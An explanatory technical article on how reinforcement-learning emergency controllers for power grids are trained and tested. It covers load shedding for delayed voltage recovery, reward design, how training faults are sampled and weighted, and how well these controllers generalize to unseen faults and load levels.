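# Generalization of learned grid emergency controllers to unseen faults and operating conditions

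## What does a learned emergency controller do, and what counts as an unseen condition?

Emergency control of a power grid consists of fast, drastic actions that stop a disturbance from growing into a blackout. Operators or automatic devices disconnect customers (load shedding), trip generators, switch in resistors that brake generators, or split the network into islands. In preventive control, operators adjust the output of power plants before a disturbance so that the grid can survive, for example, the loss of any one line or generator. *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023) describes emergency control as the safety net for severe or improbable disturbances and puts the time available for computing a response at under five seconds.

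Most emergency control today follows fixed rules and prepared tables. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to replace these with a learned controller, a neural network that maps recent grid measurements to emergency actions. They train it in a grid simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The network's input-output rule is called its policy. Training covers only a sample of contingencies, which are disturbances such as a short circuit or the loss of a line or generator. A real grid will eventually suffer a contingency outside that sample, probably when load and generation also differ from the simulated conditions. A controller that works only on its training sample would be of little use then.

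### The seconds after a fault

When a short circuit occurs on a transmission line, voltage near the fault collapses at once. Protective relays open the breakers within a few cycles of alternating current (a cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second in North America), which clears the fault and should let voltage recover. On a hot afternoon, however, voltage may stay low if air conditioners make up much of the load. In 2006, western US utilities and a research institute tested 27 household air conditioners. According to the *Residential Air Conditioner with VFD Test Report*, the compressor motors typically stalled at 60 to 70% of nominal voltage, normally within three cycles. A stalled motor stays connected and draws a lot of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains magnetic fields and does no net work. This holds the voltage down until thermal switches inside the units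 disconnect them.

Engineers call this fault-induced delayed voltage recovery, or FIDVR. On August 5, 1997, an aircraft accident short-circuited two 500-kilovolt lines in Southern California. Voltage at one substation fell to about three quarters of its nominal value and took 25 seconds to return, and the system lost roughly 3,500 megawatts of load, according to the *Whitepaper on Transient Voltage Response Criteria* (2022) from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. *See It Fast to Keep Calm* (Glavic, Novosel and colleagues, 2012) counts 37 FIDVR events at Southern California Edison in 2006 alone, a year of hot, humid weather and many lightning strikes. The paper classes FIDVR as a voltage-stable event rather than a voltage collapse, because the grid usually recovers once enough motors have dropped out. Until then, low voltage can trip nearby generators,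 and relays on heavily loaded lines can respond to the reactive current as if it were a fault and open sound lines.

Planners judge recovery against a time envelope, and research on learned controllers repeatedly uses one from a US utility's planning criteria. After the fault clears, voltage must return to at least 0.8 per unit (80% of nominal) within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. NERC lists nearly the same envelope as one of about a dozen examples. Some other criteria are much looser. The western grid's coordinating council requires only that voltage reach 80% of its pre-fault level within 20 seconds, and New England's operator tolerates 10 seconds below 0.8. A controller trained to the strict envelope will therefore cut off customers in some cases that would meet the western criterion. NERC also warns that meeting the voltage criterion everywhere in a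 simulation does not confirm that the system is secure, because voltage is only a proxy for the many other quantities that can go wrong.

### Relays, tables and optimization

The usual defense against FIDVR is the under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) relay, a local device that disconnects a block of load when voltage at its substation stays below a set threshold. These relays are fast and simple, but they don't communicate with other substations, so several may shed load when one would have been enough. Control room operators use a slower method, picking the entry closest to the present situation from tables of prepared actions.

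Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that both the relay settings and the tables depend on offline studies of a few typical or worst-case conditions. Engineers choose the relay settings once and leave them unchanged. The tables work only if someone has time to find the right row, but the 2011 blackout in the southwestern United States and Mexico unfolded in 11 minutes, with several events less than five seconds apart.

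Like a lookup table, a learned policy is prepared offline from a sample of simulated conditions and normally stays fixed once in service. Its advantage is that it is a continuous rule, which gives some response to every combination of measurements, including those between and beyond the table's entries. The case for learned controllers therefore depends heavily on whether they generalize well enough for those responses to be good.

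Glavic and colleagues separate event-based control, which carries out a stored response when it recognizes a listed event, from response-based control, which measures how severe a disturbance is and repeats or adjusts its actions. The learned controllers for load shedding are response-based, which helps with unseen faults. They react to voltages without having to identify the fault, so a short circuit at an unfamiliar place can still produce a familiar pattern of inputs.

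Published tests usually compare the learned controller with the UVLS relay and with model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the grid to predict how voltages would evolve under different sequences of load shedding, and solves an optimization problem to find the best sequence that respects the limits. It coordinates substations, which the relay cannot do, but its decisions are only as good as its model, and it is slow. In the 2019 tests it needed about 24 seconds of computation on average for simulated events that lasted eight seconds. It could not have acted in time, so it serves there mainly as a benchmark for good decisions. The relay is a practical alternative already used in the field, but it is a weak baseline for a controller that receives measurements from many buses (the nodes of the network) at once.

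### Control as a decision process

To train a controller, researchers first formulate the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards. In a grid, the transition rule follows from physics, and the simulator computes each transition by solving differential equations for generators and motors and algebraic equations for the network.

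Huang and colleagues built an open-source platform for this purpose, RLGC (Reinforcement Learning for Grid Control). It connects a grid simulator written in Java to standard learning software in Python, and the user describes the network and the training run in two configuration files. In their experiments, the simulator advances in steps of 2 milliseconds and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, or once every 50 steps. Each training episode starts from normal operation, applies a fault at one second, and then continues with the controller acting on the grid.

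Their load-shedding controller worked on a standard 39-bus test network, modified so that air-conditioner motors made up half the load at three buses. It received eight voltages and the fraction of load still connected at each of the three buses. A single snapshot of these eleven measurements cannot show whether voltage is rising or falling, so the input combined the ten most recent snapshots, giving 110 numbers that covered about one second. At every step, the controller could shed either nothing or 20% of the initial load at each of the three buses, which allowed eight combinations. A neural network estimated the long-run reward of each combination, and the controller chose the one with the highest estimate.

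*Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the same platform on a 300-bus network. Its controller received 154 voltages and 46 load fractions as input and could shed any amount from 0 to 20% of the load at each of 46 buses. The formulation also applies to actions other than load shedding. For a braking resistor, the 2019 controller received the speeds and rotor angles of four generators and chose at each step whether the brake was on or off.

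The reward tells the training algorithm what counts as good control. For load shedding the 2019 study used, at each step,

r = c₁ Σ ΔVᵢ − c₂ Σ ΔPⱼ − c₃ u

Here ΔVᵢ is how far the voltage at bus i falls below the envelope, written as a negative number, or zero if there is no shortfall. The envelope is 0.7 per unit for the first 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, then 0.8 until 0.5 seconds, 0.9 until 1.5 seconds, and 0.95 from then on. ΔPⱼ is the load shed at bus j in that step, and u penalizes invalid orders, such as shedding at a bus that has no load left. The weights were c₁ = 260, c₂ = 150 and c₃ = 3. If any voltage is still below 0.95 more than four seconds after the fault clears, −1,000 replaces the whole sum. The 2021 study used −10,000 instead.

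As an example with invented numbers, suppose 0.6 seconds have passed since the fault cleared, so the threshold is 0.9. Three of the eight monitored voltages are 0.78, 0.82 and 0.88, and the other five are 0.96. The shortfalls of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.02 add up to 0.22, so the voltage term is 260 × (−0.22) = −57.2. The controller sheds 20% of a 200-megawatt load, which is 40 megawatts, or 0.4 if one unit of power is 100 megawatts. The penalty for shedding it is 150 × 0.4 = 60. No order is invalid, so the reward for the step is −57.2 − 60 = −117.2.

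Doing nothing would have scored −57.2 for that step, so a controller that optimized only the current step's score would never shed. But suppose shedding the 40 megawatts brings all voltages above 0.9 by the next step, and that they would otherwise stay where they are. Shedding then avoids a penalty of 57.2 at every later step, which outweighs its own penalty after two steps. Beyond 1.5 seconds the threshold rises to 0.95, the same three voltages fall short by 0.37 in total, and each step of waiting adds a penalty of 96.2. The training algorithm has to find this tradeoff between an immediate penalty and lower penalties later.

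Huang and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, so the trade-off between voltage and disconnected customers is a design choice. The reward penalizes failed recovery but does not forbid it. In the units above, the penalty for one step of failure equals the penalty for shedding 667 megawatts. Results are often given as a win rate, the share of scenarios in which the controller earns more reward than a named baseline. A controller can therefore win a scenario in which the grid does not recover, provided that the baseline earns even less reward.

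### What training optimizes

A scenario, in what follows, is one simulated test. It combines a power flow case (a snapshot of generation, load and network before the fault), a contingency, and a set of parameters for the dynamic models of motors and generators. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ pₖ Rₖ(π)

where pₖ is the probability with which training draws scenario k and Rₖ(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy earns in it. Huang and colleagues write the same idea in their 2021 paper with two distributions, one over grid environments and one over contingencies.

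If training never draws a scenario, its pₖ is zero and the scenario doesn't affect J. A policy that rescues the grid in that scenario can therefore have the same J as one that lets it fail. Any success outside the sample has to come from similarity to scenarios inside it and from how the neural network interpolates between training points. The 2019 load-shedding controller trained on six distinct faults (short circuits at three buses, each lasting 0.05 or 0.08 seconds) and on episodes without a fault.

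Scenarios with a small weight fare only a little better. For example, training might draw one scenario once in a thousand episodes. Policy A averages −200 in the common scenarios and −300 in the rare one. Policy B sheds slightly less load and averages −198 in the common scenarios, but it fails in the rare one and scores −1,300. The overall averages are −200.1 for A and −199.1 for B, so training prefers B. A failure penalty of −10,000 would put A ahead, but B would lead again if the scenario were ten times rarer.

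Domain randomization, which trains one policy across many randomly varied simulator settings, gives a wider range of scenarios positive weight in the training objective, but that objective is still an average over those scenarios. The 2021 paper criticizes earlier grid controllers for relying on the "unwarranted generalization capability" of neural networks when conditions differ from those in the training set.

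### Ways for a scenario to be new

Research on generalization in reinforcement learning treats each variant of a task as a separate decision process, identified by a context. For a grid, the context would be the full description of a scenario. Training draws from one set of contexts and testing from another, and a held-out scenario is one that appears only in the test set. Held-out scenarios can be new in several respects, which affect different parts of the decision process.

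A fault at a new location or of a new duration changes the state from which the controller starts. The location determines which voltages sag and the duration affects how many motors stall, but the same equipment responds. A new load level or generation pattern changes both the starting state and the grid's remaining margin, so the same amount of load shedding may no longer be enough.

A new topology, such as one with a line out of service for maintenance, changes the transition rule, so the same action at the same voltages has a different effect. The controllers above receive voltages and load fractions but not a list of which lines are in service, so they can detect the change only by how it affects those inputs.

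Load composition is even harder to detect in advance. Two substations may draw the same power before a fault even though one feeds mostly air conditioners and the other mostly heaters. The controller's inputs from the two are almost identical until the voltage drops, and then the loads behave quite differently. Errors in the simulator's motor parameters pose the same problem, because the real grid then follows a transition rule that was absent from training.

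Finally, the grid may behave as it did in training while the measurements differ because of noise, delay, lost data or deliberate falsification. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) isolates this change in a different control problem, setting generator output. The experiment freezes a trained policy and tests it under stronger load uncertainty than in training. When the quality of the load information changes, only the 37 inputs that carry it change, and the other inputs keep their form.

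How far a test lies from the training sample matters as much as the way in which it is new. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the usual distinction between interpolation, where test values lie within the range of the training values, and extrapolation, where they lie outside it. A scenario with several dimensions can involve both. In the 2019 load-shedding tests, a 0.02-second fault falls between trained durations, and a 0.1-second fault exceeds the longest. The 2021 study trained at system-wide load levels of 100, 120 and 135% of the base case. Its test at 107.7% is interpolation, while its tests at 92.4% and 142.1%, deliberately included as outliers, are extrapolation.

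Fault locations and grid topologies have no natural order, so it makes little sense to say that bus 9 lies "between" buses 8 and 12. Electrical distance would be a better guide than bus numbers, but even that is not a single scale. Interpolation is also safe only where the response is smooth. In the two-area network on which the 2019 study tested its braking resistor, the generators stay synchronized without the brake after a fault of up to 0.583 seconds, but lose synchronism if the fault lasts even a few milliseconds longer. Training on durations on either side of this boundary can teach a policy about it, but if the durations are widely spaced, the policy may not learn exactly where the boundary lies.

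The generalization gap puts a number on the loss. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it, by analogy with ordinary supervised learning, as performance in training minus performance in testing:

gap = J(training scenarios) − J(held-out scenarios)

The gap is easy to misread. A policy that performs badly everywhere has a small gap, and a large gap may not reflect a flaw in the policy, because at 142% load even a perfect controller must shed more load and gets a lower reward. Comparing the policy with MPC or a relay on the same held-out scenarios partly corrects for this, though the baseline may also perform badly under the new conditions.

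More training cannot close every performance gap. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on an earlier result that, for certain families of environments, no method can find the optimal policy for each environment without some experience of that environment. It therefore aims for a small average gap. A grid controller can face a similar limit. If two load mixes produce the same voltages in the first tenths of a second after a fault but require different amounts of shedding, a policy that receives only those voltages must give the same order in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one.

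## How are the training faults chosen, and can rare ones be given more weight?

The designers of a learned controller cannot simulate every scenario, so they must decide which ones to simulate and how often. A scenario affects the training objective only if it is drawn during training. *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a load-shedding controller trained on a synthetic model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. Its designers prepared 1,440 hourly power flow cases for two summer months and considered faults lasting from the normal 3 or 4 cycles up to 25. Combining every bus, every whole number of cycles from 4 to 25 and every power flow case would give 3,000 × 22 × 1,440 scenarios, or about 95 million. *Generating quality datasets for real-time security assessment* (Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac, 2023) reports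 that one dynamic simulation of a large system can take up to 56 seconds. At that speed, one pass through all 95 million scenarios would take the Texas team's 840 processor cores about 73 days, and training needs many passes.

The number of possible faults grows even faster when several lines can fail at once. A grid with 1,000 lines has about 500,000 pairs of lines and 41 billion sets of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but a few may black out the grid, and a small random sample will probably miss them. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still lists robust performance under rare but critical contingencies among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in power systems. Catastrophic events seldom happen in the real world, but a simulator can produce them on demand, as Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Designers can therefore choose how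 often a fault appears in training, as well as its location and duration.

### Operating conditions

The simplest method is to draw scenarios uniformly at random. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) began each of its 10,000 training episodes by randomly choosing one of four line outages, each with a probability of one quarter. A long line through a forest may fail 20 times as often as a short line in a city, but uniform sampling gives both the same weight. Training therefore maximizes average performance over a different mix of faults than a real grid would experience.

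Uniform draws also leave gaps when the sample is small. Latin hypercube sampling reduces these gaps. To choose ten values of total load, for example, it divides the load distribution into ten bands of equal probability and takes one value from each. Ten independent draws would miss the highest band 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Power system variables depend on one another, which complicates sampling. Wind farms in the same region tend to produce a lot of power at the same time, and an output level makes sense only for a generator that is running. Bugaje and colleagues criticize generic sampling methods, including the Latin hypercube, for ignoring such dependencies and generating many irrelevant conditions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Smart sampling for reduced and representative power system scenario selection*, developed a hierarchical version of the Latin hypercube that accounts for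 which generators are running as well as their output levels, and accepts load distributions of any shape. The Texas team used this method to reduce its 1,440 power flow cases to 100 for training.

A Latin hypercube guarantees coverage only of each variable separately, so it can miss dangerous combinations. For example, a grid may be in danger only when high load coincides with low wind. If ten samples cover both variables, the highest tenth of load is paired with the lowest tenth of wind in only one set of samples out of ten, on average.

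A sample that mimics normal operation will contain few dangerous conditions, but concentrating the sample on the boundary between secure and insecure operation will misrepresent normal operation. Bugaje and colleagues tried to balance these aims by broadly covering all physically feasible conditions. They trained a decision tree to label operating conditions on a 118-bus network as secure or insecure. With their balanced dataset, the tree labeled rare conditions with 97% accuracy and beat trees trained on two baseline datasets by 41% and 20%. The tree is a classifier, so the result isn't direct evidence about control, but it shows how strongly performance on rare conditions can depend on the choice of training data.

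### Fault locations and durations

The Texas team ranked candidate fault locations by critical clearing time, the longest fault that the grid can survive at a given location and operating condition. Engineers find it by bisection. Suppose the generators stay synchronized after a 4-cycle fault but not after a 24-cycle fault. A simulation at 14 cycles shows which half of the interval contains the limit, and five simulations narrow the interval to less than one cycle. The stability margin is the critical clearing time minus the actual fault duration, so a negative margin means that the grid loses stability.

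Huang and colleagues calculated the critical clearing time for every high-voltage bus, then chose 140 fault buses by clearing-time rank and position in the network, so that the list would include mild and severe faults from the whole system. Combined with the 100 power flow cases, these gave 14,000 training scenarios, about one for every 6,800 in the full set of 95 million. Since 140 × 100 is 14,000, each pair of bus and power flow case can have had only one fault duration.

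Critical clearing time is an imperfect guide here because it normally measures whether generators stay synchronized, whereas the Texas controller sheds load to correct slow voltage recovery. A fault that poses little threat to synchronism may still stall many air conditioners. The ranking can also change with load and generation, so a location that seems mild in one power flow case may be severe in another.

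### Returning to difficult scenarios

In each training iteration, the Texas team drew 40 of the 140 fault buses and 30 of the 100 power flow cases and simulated all 1,200 combinations. Training converged after about 200 iterations and 110 hours. With uniform draws, a given scenario would come up about 17 times. Part of this effort went to easy cases, since 2,687 of the 14,000 scenarios required no load shedding.

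Curriculum learning changes how often each scenario appears during training. It usually starts with easy cases and gradually moves to difficult ones. Huang and colleagues found it hard to say in advance which cases were easy, because that depended on both the power flow case and the fault, so they used two stages instead. In the first, all scenarios were equally likely, and the aim was a policy that handled most of them. In the second, the training program marked a scenario as difficult whenever its total reward fell below a threshold, then mixed a fixed number of difficult scenarios with others. The list of difficult scenarios could change as the policy improved. The team trained separate controllers for the main load centers in this way, then trained them together so that they would coordinate.

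To use invented numbers, suppose 500 of the 14,000 scenarios fall below the threshold and the second stage reserves 300 of the 1,200 places for them. Each difficult scenario then appears in 60% of iterations instead of 8.6%, or seven times as often.

A threshold on raw reward selects both scenarios that the policy handles badly and scenarios in which even a perfect policy would have to shed a lot of load. Extra training can help only with the first kind. Comparing the policy's reward with that of a relay or an MPC controller in the same scenario would separate the two better, although the team lacked the computing resources to run MPC on a network this large.

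It is also unclear how much the curriculum contributed to the result, since the paper reports no run without one. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, covers a related problem in which a controller prevents overloads by switching lines and substations. It describes one controller that improved after training on three levels of difficulty, from easy to hard, and another approach that instead gives priority to difficult episodes, on the grounds that easy ones rarely require the controller to act.

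### Training with very many contingencies

Adding more training contingencies improves coverage but can prevent training from converging. In *Transient Stability Enhancement via a Scalable RL Method with VSG Parameter Tuning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often training converged on a 140-bus network. Their controller adjusts the virtual inertia of 15 inverters that imitate conventional generators, and it does so in advance for a given contingency, not in the seconds after a fault. With 100 contingencies, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm converged in 3 of 20 runs. With 500 or 1,000, it converged in 1 of 20.

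They solved the problem by dividing the contingencies into groups. For each contingency, they simulated the voltage drop at every inverter during the fault and identified the inverters near enough to help. An optimization program then grouped contingencies that shared the same inverters. Each group got its own controller, which adjusted only those inverters. All 20 runs converged, even with 1,000 contingencies. The gain in stability was much smaller than the gain in convergence. On an index where higher values mean more stability, the average over 1,000 contingencies was 44.1 with default settings, 45.9 with standard training and 46.8 with grouping.

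Grouping by contingency is harder to use in an emergency because selecting the right controller requires identifying the fault first. An unlisted fault might not clearly belong to any group. The Texas team avoided having to identify the fault by dividing its problem by load center.

### Drawing a rare fault more often than it occurs

Suppose the designers know the natural probability pₖ of each scenario and want the policy with the best average over those probabilities, but some dangerous scenarios are too rare to appear often in training. Importance sampling lets them draw scenarios with different probabilities qₖ and correct for the difference. The derivation takes one line:

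J(π) = Σ pₖ Rₖ(π) = Σ qₖ (pₖ / qₖ) Rₖ(π)

Multiplying and dividing by qₖ does not change the value, as long as qₖ is above zero wherever pₖ is. The right-hand side is an average over the new probabilities, with each reward weighted by pₖ / qₖ. With N training episodes, the estimate of J is the sum of the weighted rewards divided by N.

Take a fault with a natural probability of 0.001 and a training run of 10,000 episodes. The fault occurs about 10 times. By chance the count varies with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the estimate of the fault's contribution to the average has a relative standard error of about 32%. Now draw the fault with probability 0.1. It occurs about 1,000 times with a standard deviation of 30, and each occurrence has a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. The relative error falls to about 3%. Reaching that accuracy at the natural rate would take about 1.1 million episodes.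 (The calculation assumes that the fault earns the same reward every time.)

Whether 0.1 is a good rate depends on how much worse the reward is for the rare fault than for other episodes. If every other episode earns −200 and the rare fault earns −10,000, oversampling the fault reduces the standard error of the overall average from 3.1 to about 0.4. If the fault earns only −1,300, oversampling raises the error from 0.35 to 0.63, because the fault takes up far more episodes than its contribution to the average justifies. The error is smallest when the fault's share of episodes equals its share of the overall average, which is about 5% for a reward of −10,000 and 0.6% for −1,300.

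Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, turned this principle into a learning algorithm. In their model, each step of the simulation follows

p(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′ | s, a) + ε g(s′ | s)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The function f describes normal operation, g describes what happens in a rare event, and ε is the event's true probability. The user of the simulator knows ε and can replace it with another rate ε̂, but cannot change f or g. A transition into a rare event is then weighted by ε / ε̂, and any other transition by (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂). The algorithm starts with ε̂ = ½ and adjusts it during learning toward the share of the total value that comes from rare events.

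Frank and colleagues proved convergence results for estimating how well a fixed policy performs. When the algorithm stores a separate value for every state, the estimates converge to the true values, and the sampling rate converges to its target if the target lies within preset bounds. When a linear function approximates the values, the estimates converge to the same result as ordinary learning at natural rates. They did not prove that the algorithm finds the best policy or that it converges with a neural network, and a learned grid controller would need both guarantees.

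One of their experiments simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm settled on a rate of about one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimate of the policy's value converged quickly, while ordinary learning produced noisy estimates and took much longer to reach the same value.

The model requires that rare events occur independently of the controller's actions. This is true of the short circuit that starts an emergency, but not of a line that trips later because the controller shed too little load, since the policy changes the probability of that event. Later research, though not on power grids, has addressed harder versions of the problem. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with improving a policy, not just evaluating it, when improbable settings of the environment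 strongly affect its average performance. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimated the probability of a policy's rare failures with orders of magnitude fewer samples than baseline methods needed.

Even the natural probabilities of grid faults are uncertain. In *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that most storm studies sample component failures independently, although a hurricane hits neighboring lines together. If each of two lines has a 1% chance of failing in a storm, independence implies a 0.01% chance of losing both. If they always fail together, the chance is 1%, so an importance weight for the double outage that assumes independence would be wrong by a factor of 100.

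### Leaving out the weights

Importance sampling with correct weights makes the estimate of the average more accurate, but it doesn't make the controller more cautious. In the earlier example, policy A scores −200 in common scenarios and −300 in the rare one, while policy B scores −198 and −1,300. Training at natural rates selects B, and so does training that draws the rare scenario 10% of the time and applies the weights.

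Without the weights, the averages become

- A: 0.9 × (−200) + 0.1 × (−300) = −210
- B: 0.9 × (−198) + 0.1 × (−1,300) = −308.2

A now scores much higher than B in training, which optimizes the policy as if the rare fault were 100 times as common as it really is. In this example, A overtakes B once the rare scenario makes up more than 0.2% of episodes.

However, A sheds a little more load than B in the common scenarios, where B's amount would have been enough. Some designers would accept this, because a blackout may disconnect everyone and the reward function may understate that harm. They could get a similar effect by increasing the penalty for failure, but the rare fault would still appear only about 10 times in 10,000 episodes, so the policy would have few chances to learn to handle it.

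Oversampling rare scenarios causes unnecessary load shedding mainly when their measurements resemble those of common scenarios. If the controller can distinguish them, it can learn a different response for each. The second stage of the Texas curriculum made difficult scenarios more frequent, and Huang and colleagues mention no weights to correct for this. Their controller still shed no load in any of the 2,687 training scenarios that needed none. This suggests that a controller can train more on difficult scenarios without learning to shed load when none is needed, though it may have shed more than necessary in the other 11,313 scenarios.

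### Searching for dangerous cases

All of this assumes that designers know which rare scenarios are dangerous. Several methods search for dangerous scenarios, usually by simulating a batch of cases, keeping the ones closest to failure, and looking for similar ones.

In *A rare event approach to build security analysis tools*, Fonteneau-Belmudes, Ernst and Wehenkel searched for dangerous triple line outages on a 118-bus network. To measure their method, they first checked all 895,649 triple outages that leave the network connected. In 187 of them, the power flow calculation found no stable operating point. Their search uses the number of iterations this calculation needs as a sign of how close the grid is to trouble. It also places the buses on a map according to electrical distance, so neighboring points represent outages with similar effects. In each round, the program draws 200 outages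 from a bell-shaped distribution over this map, keeps the 10 worst, and centers the next distribution on them.

The search found its first dangerous outage after 1,403 checks on average, compared with 4,770 for random screening. But the distribution then tended to narrow around that outage, and the average number of different dangerous outages found rose only slowly above one. Random screening of 10,000 outages would find about two. The method is useful for showing that a dangerous outage exists, but it would need changes to supply a varied training set.

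Subset simulation avoids part of this problem by approaching the rare event through a series of nested events, each less rare than the one inside it (Zuev, 2015, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*). *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2025) applied the method to a 9-bus network with three uncertain loads and two uncertain wind speeds. The fault was always the same short circuit, cleared after six cycles, and only the operating conditions varied.

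The researchers drew 1,000 operating conditions, calculated the stability margin of each, and kept the 100 with the smallest margins. They used the largest of those 100 margins as a threshold and generated 900 new conditions from the 100, all with margins at or below it. They repeated the procedure until the threshold reached zero. Each of the three intermediate stages kept 10% of the conditions from the stage before, and on average about 49% of the final batch was unstable, so the estimated probability of instability is 0.1³ × 0.489, or about 0.05%.

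A subset simulation run took about 3,700 evaluations of the margin and produced 489 unstable samples on average. Plain random sampling with the same number of evaluations produced an average of 1.6, and 22 of 100 such runs found none. The relative error of the estimated probability was 33% with subset simulation and 69% with plain random sampling. Most of the instability occurred when consumption at one bus was unusually low, so designers who checked only peak load would have missed these conditions.

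Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework*, reduced the number of simulations much further. Kriging fits a smooth statistical model to a few simulated cases, which then gives a predicted stability margin and a measure of uncertainty for any new operating condition. The procedure starts with 50 simulations and a pool of 100,000 unsimulated conditions. Each round, it selects the 10 conditions with the lowest ratio of predicted margin (ignoring its sign) to uncertainty, simulates them, and refits the model. For example, a condition with a predicted margin of 0.5 cycles and an uncertainty of 1 cycle has a ratio of 0.5, so it is chosen before one with a margin of 6 cycles and an uncertainty of 2, whose ratio is 3. The simulations therefore concentrate near the boundary between stable and unstable operation.

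This took 190 to 440 simulations per fault on networks of 59 and 240 buses, compared with 100,000 for the benchmark. On the 240-bus network, the process took 30 to 60 minutes per fault, while 100,000 simulations at 9 seconds each would take about ten days. The model identified at least 90% of the unstable conditions on that network, and fewer than 4% of its alarms were false. It did less well on the 59-bus network, where it found 74 to 90% of unstable conditions for the three faults least likely to cause instability, compared with 59 to 72% for a neural network trained on 5,000 simulations. The initial 50 simulations were chosen by Latin hypercube sampling and often included no unstable conditions, so sampling each variable evenly was not enough to find the rare cases.

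The Kriging procedure treats one fault at a time. Covering the 140 fault buses of the Texas study at about 300 simulations each would take 42,000 simulations, less than a fifth of the roughly 240,000 scenario draws in 200 iterations of training. The amount of computation alone therefore doesn't rule out using such a search to choose training cases, although each simulation would take longer on the larger network.

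So far, however, the outage search, subset simulation and the Kriging procedure have only been used to assess risk, and none of the three studies trained a controller on the cases it found. The sampling methods that have been used to train grid controllers are simpler: uniform draws, the hierarchical Latin hypercube, ranking by critical clearing time, the two-stage curriculum and, for settings chosen in advance, grouping by contingency.

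*Make Safe Decisions in Power System* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to combining the two lines of work. It uses a learned scheme to prepare load-shedding decisions in advance for a list of presumed faults on a 39-bus network and on the Guangdong grid in China. A policy proposes how much load to shed, and a second neural network estimates the resulting security margin. If the margin is too small, the scheme corrects the proposal. Active learning selects critical operating points for training the margin estimator, so the targeted sampling improves the check on the policy but not the policy itself. Bi and colleagues also distinguish high-risk conditions from conditions at the edge of the operating range and concentrate on the high-risk ones, although a controller that has to work outside its training sample needs both kinds.

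No sampling method can draw a type of fault that the simulator does not contain. If the simulator does not model a relay that opens a healthy line by mistake, for example, that event has q = 0 and its weight p / q is undefined. A small pool of conditions imposes a milder form of this limit. In the Kriging study, detection for one fault fell from 90% to 67% when the pool was cut from 100,000 conditions to 1,000, because the smaller pool contained too few unstable conditions to select. The Texas training used a single dynamic model for all 14,000 scenarios, so resampling them could not have exposed the controller to a different mix of motors. Domain randomization varies such settings, but only within the ranges that its designers specify.

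## How well do controllers handle new fault locations, durations and load levels?

Researchers usually test a learned controller by moving the simulated fault to other buses, changing how long it lasts, and raising or lowering the load. These changes are fairly mild, because the network and its connected equipment mostly stay the same as in training. Learned controllers generally do well in such tests and usually beat relays. How often the grid recovers is less clear, because several of the main studies report only a win rate. In the largest test, on the synthetic Texas grid, performance was clearly worse on held-out scenarios than on training scenarios, although the paper's abstract gives the opposite impression.

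### Load shedding on test networks

Huang and colleagues trained the 2019 load-shedding controller on faults at buses 4, 15 and 21 of the 39-bus network, then tested it on 960 scenarios. These combined 30 fault buses, four fault durations from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds, four load levels from 80 to 120% of the base case, and two sets of air-conditioner parameters. In 498 scenarios, voltage recovered without any load shedding. In the other 462, the controller outperformed UVLS relays 92.22% of the time and did worse in about 36 scenarios.

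Three of the 30 fault buses were also used in training, so a tenth of the scenarios had a familiar fault location, though at a new load level. The paper gives one win rate for the whole set, which could hide much worse performance in scenarios far from the training sample. For example, 60 of the 960 scenarios combine the longest fault with the highest load. If all 36 losses were among those 60, the controller would lose 60% of the most demanding scenarios and still have a win rate of 92%.

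The paper describes one scenario at that extreme, a 0.1-second fault at bus 3 with 120% load and altered motor parameters. The learned controller scored −1,272 and the relays −3,779. The controller restored the voltage on time at all three load buses and shed no load at bus 4, where the relays disconnected 120 megawatts. This scenario shows that the controller can extrapolate in load and duration at once, but not how often it succeeds.

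In *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the same network and training faults as for the 2019 controller, but trained with parallel augmented random search (PARS), a method that perturbs the policy's weights at random and keeps the directions that raise reward. In 120 tests covering 30 buses and four durations, the new controller beat the relays every time load shedding was necessary. Better training may explain only part of the improvement on the earlier 92%, because these tests did not vary the load level or motor parameters, and the new controller, unlike the 2019 one, could choose how much load to shed at each step.

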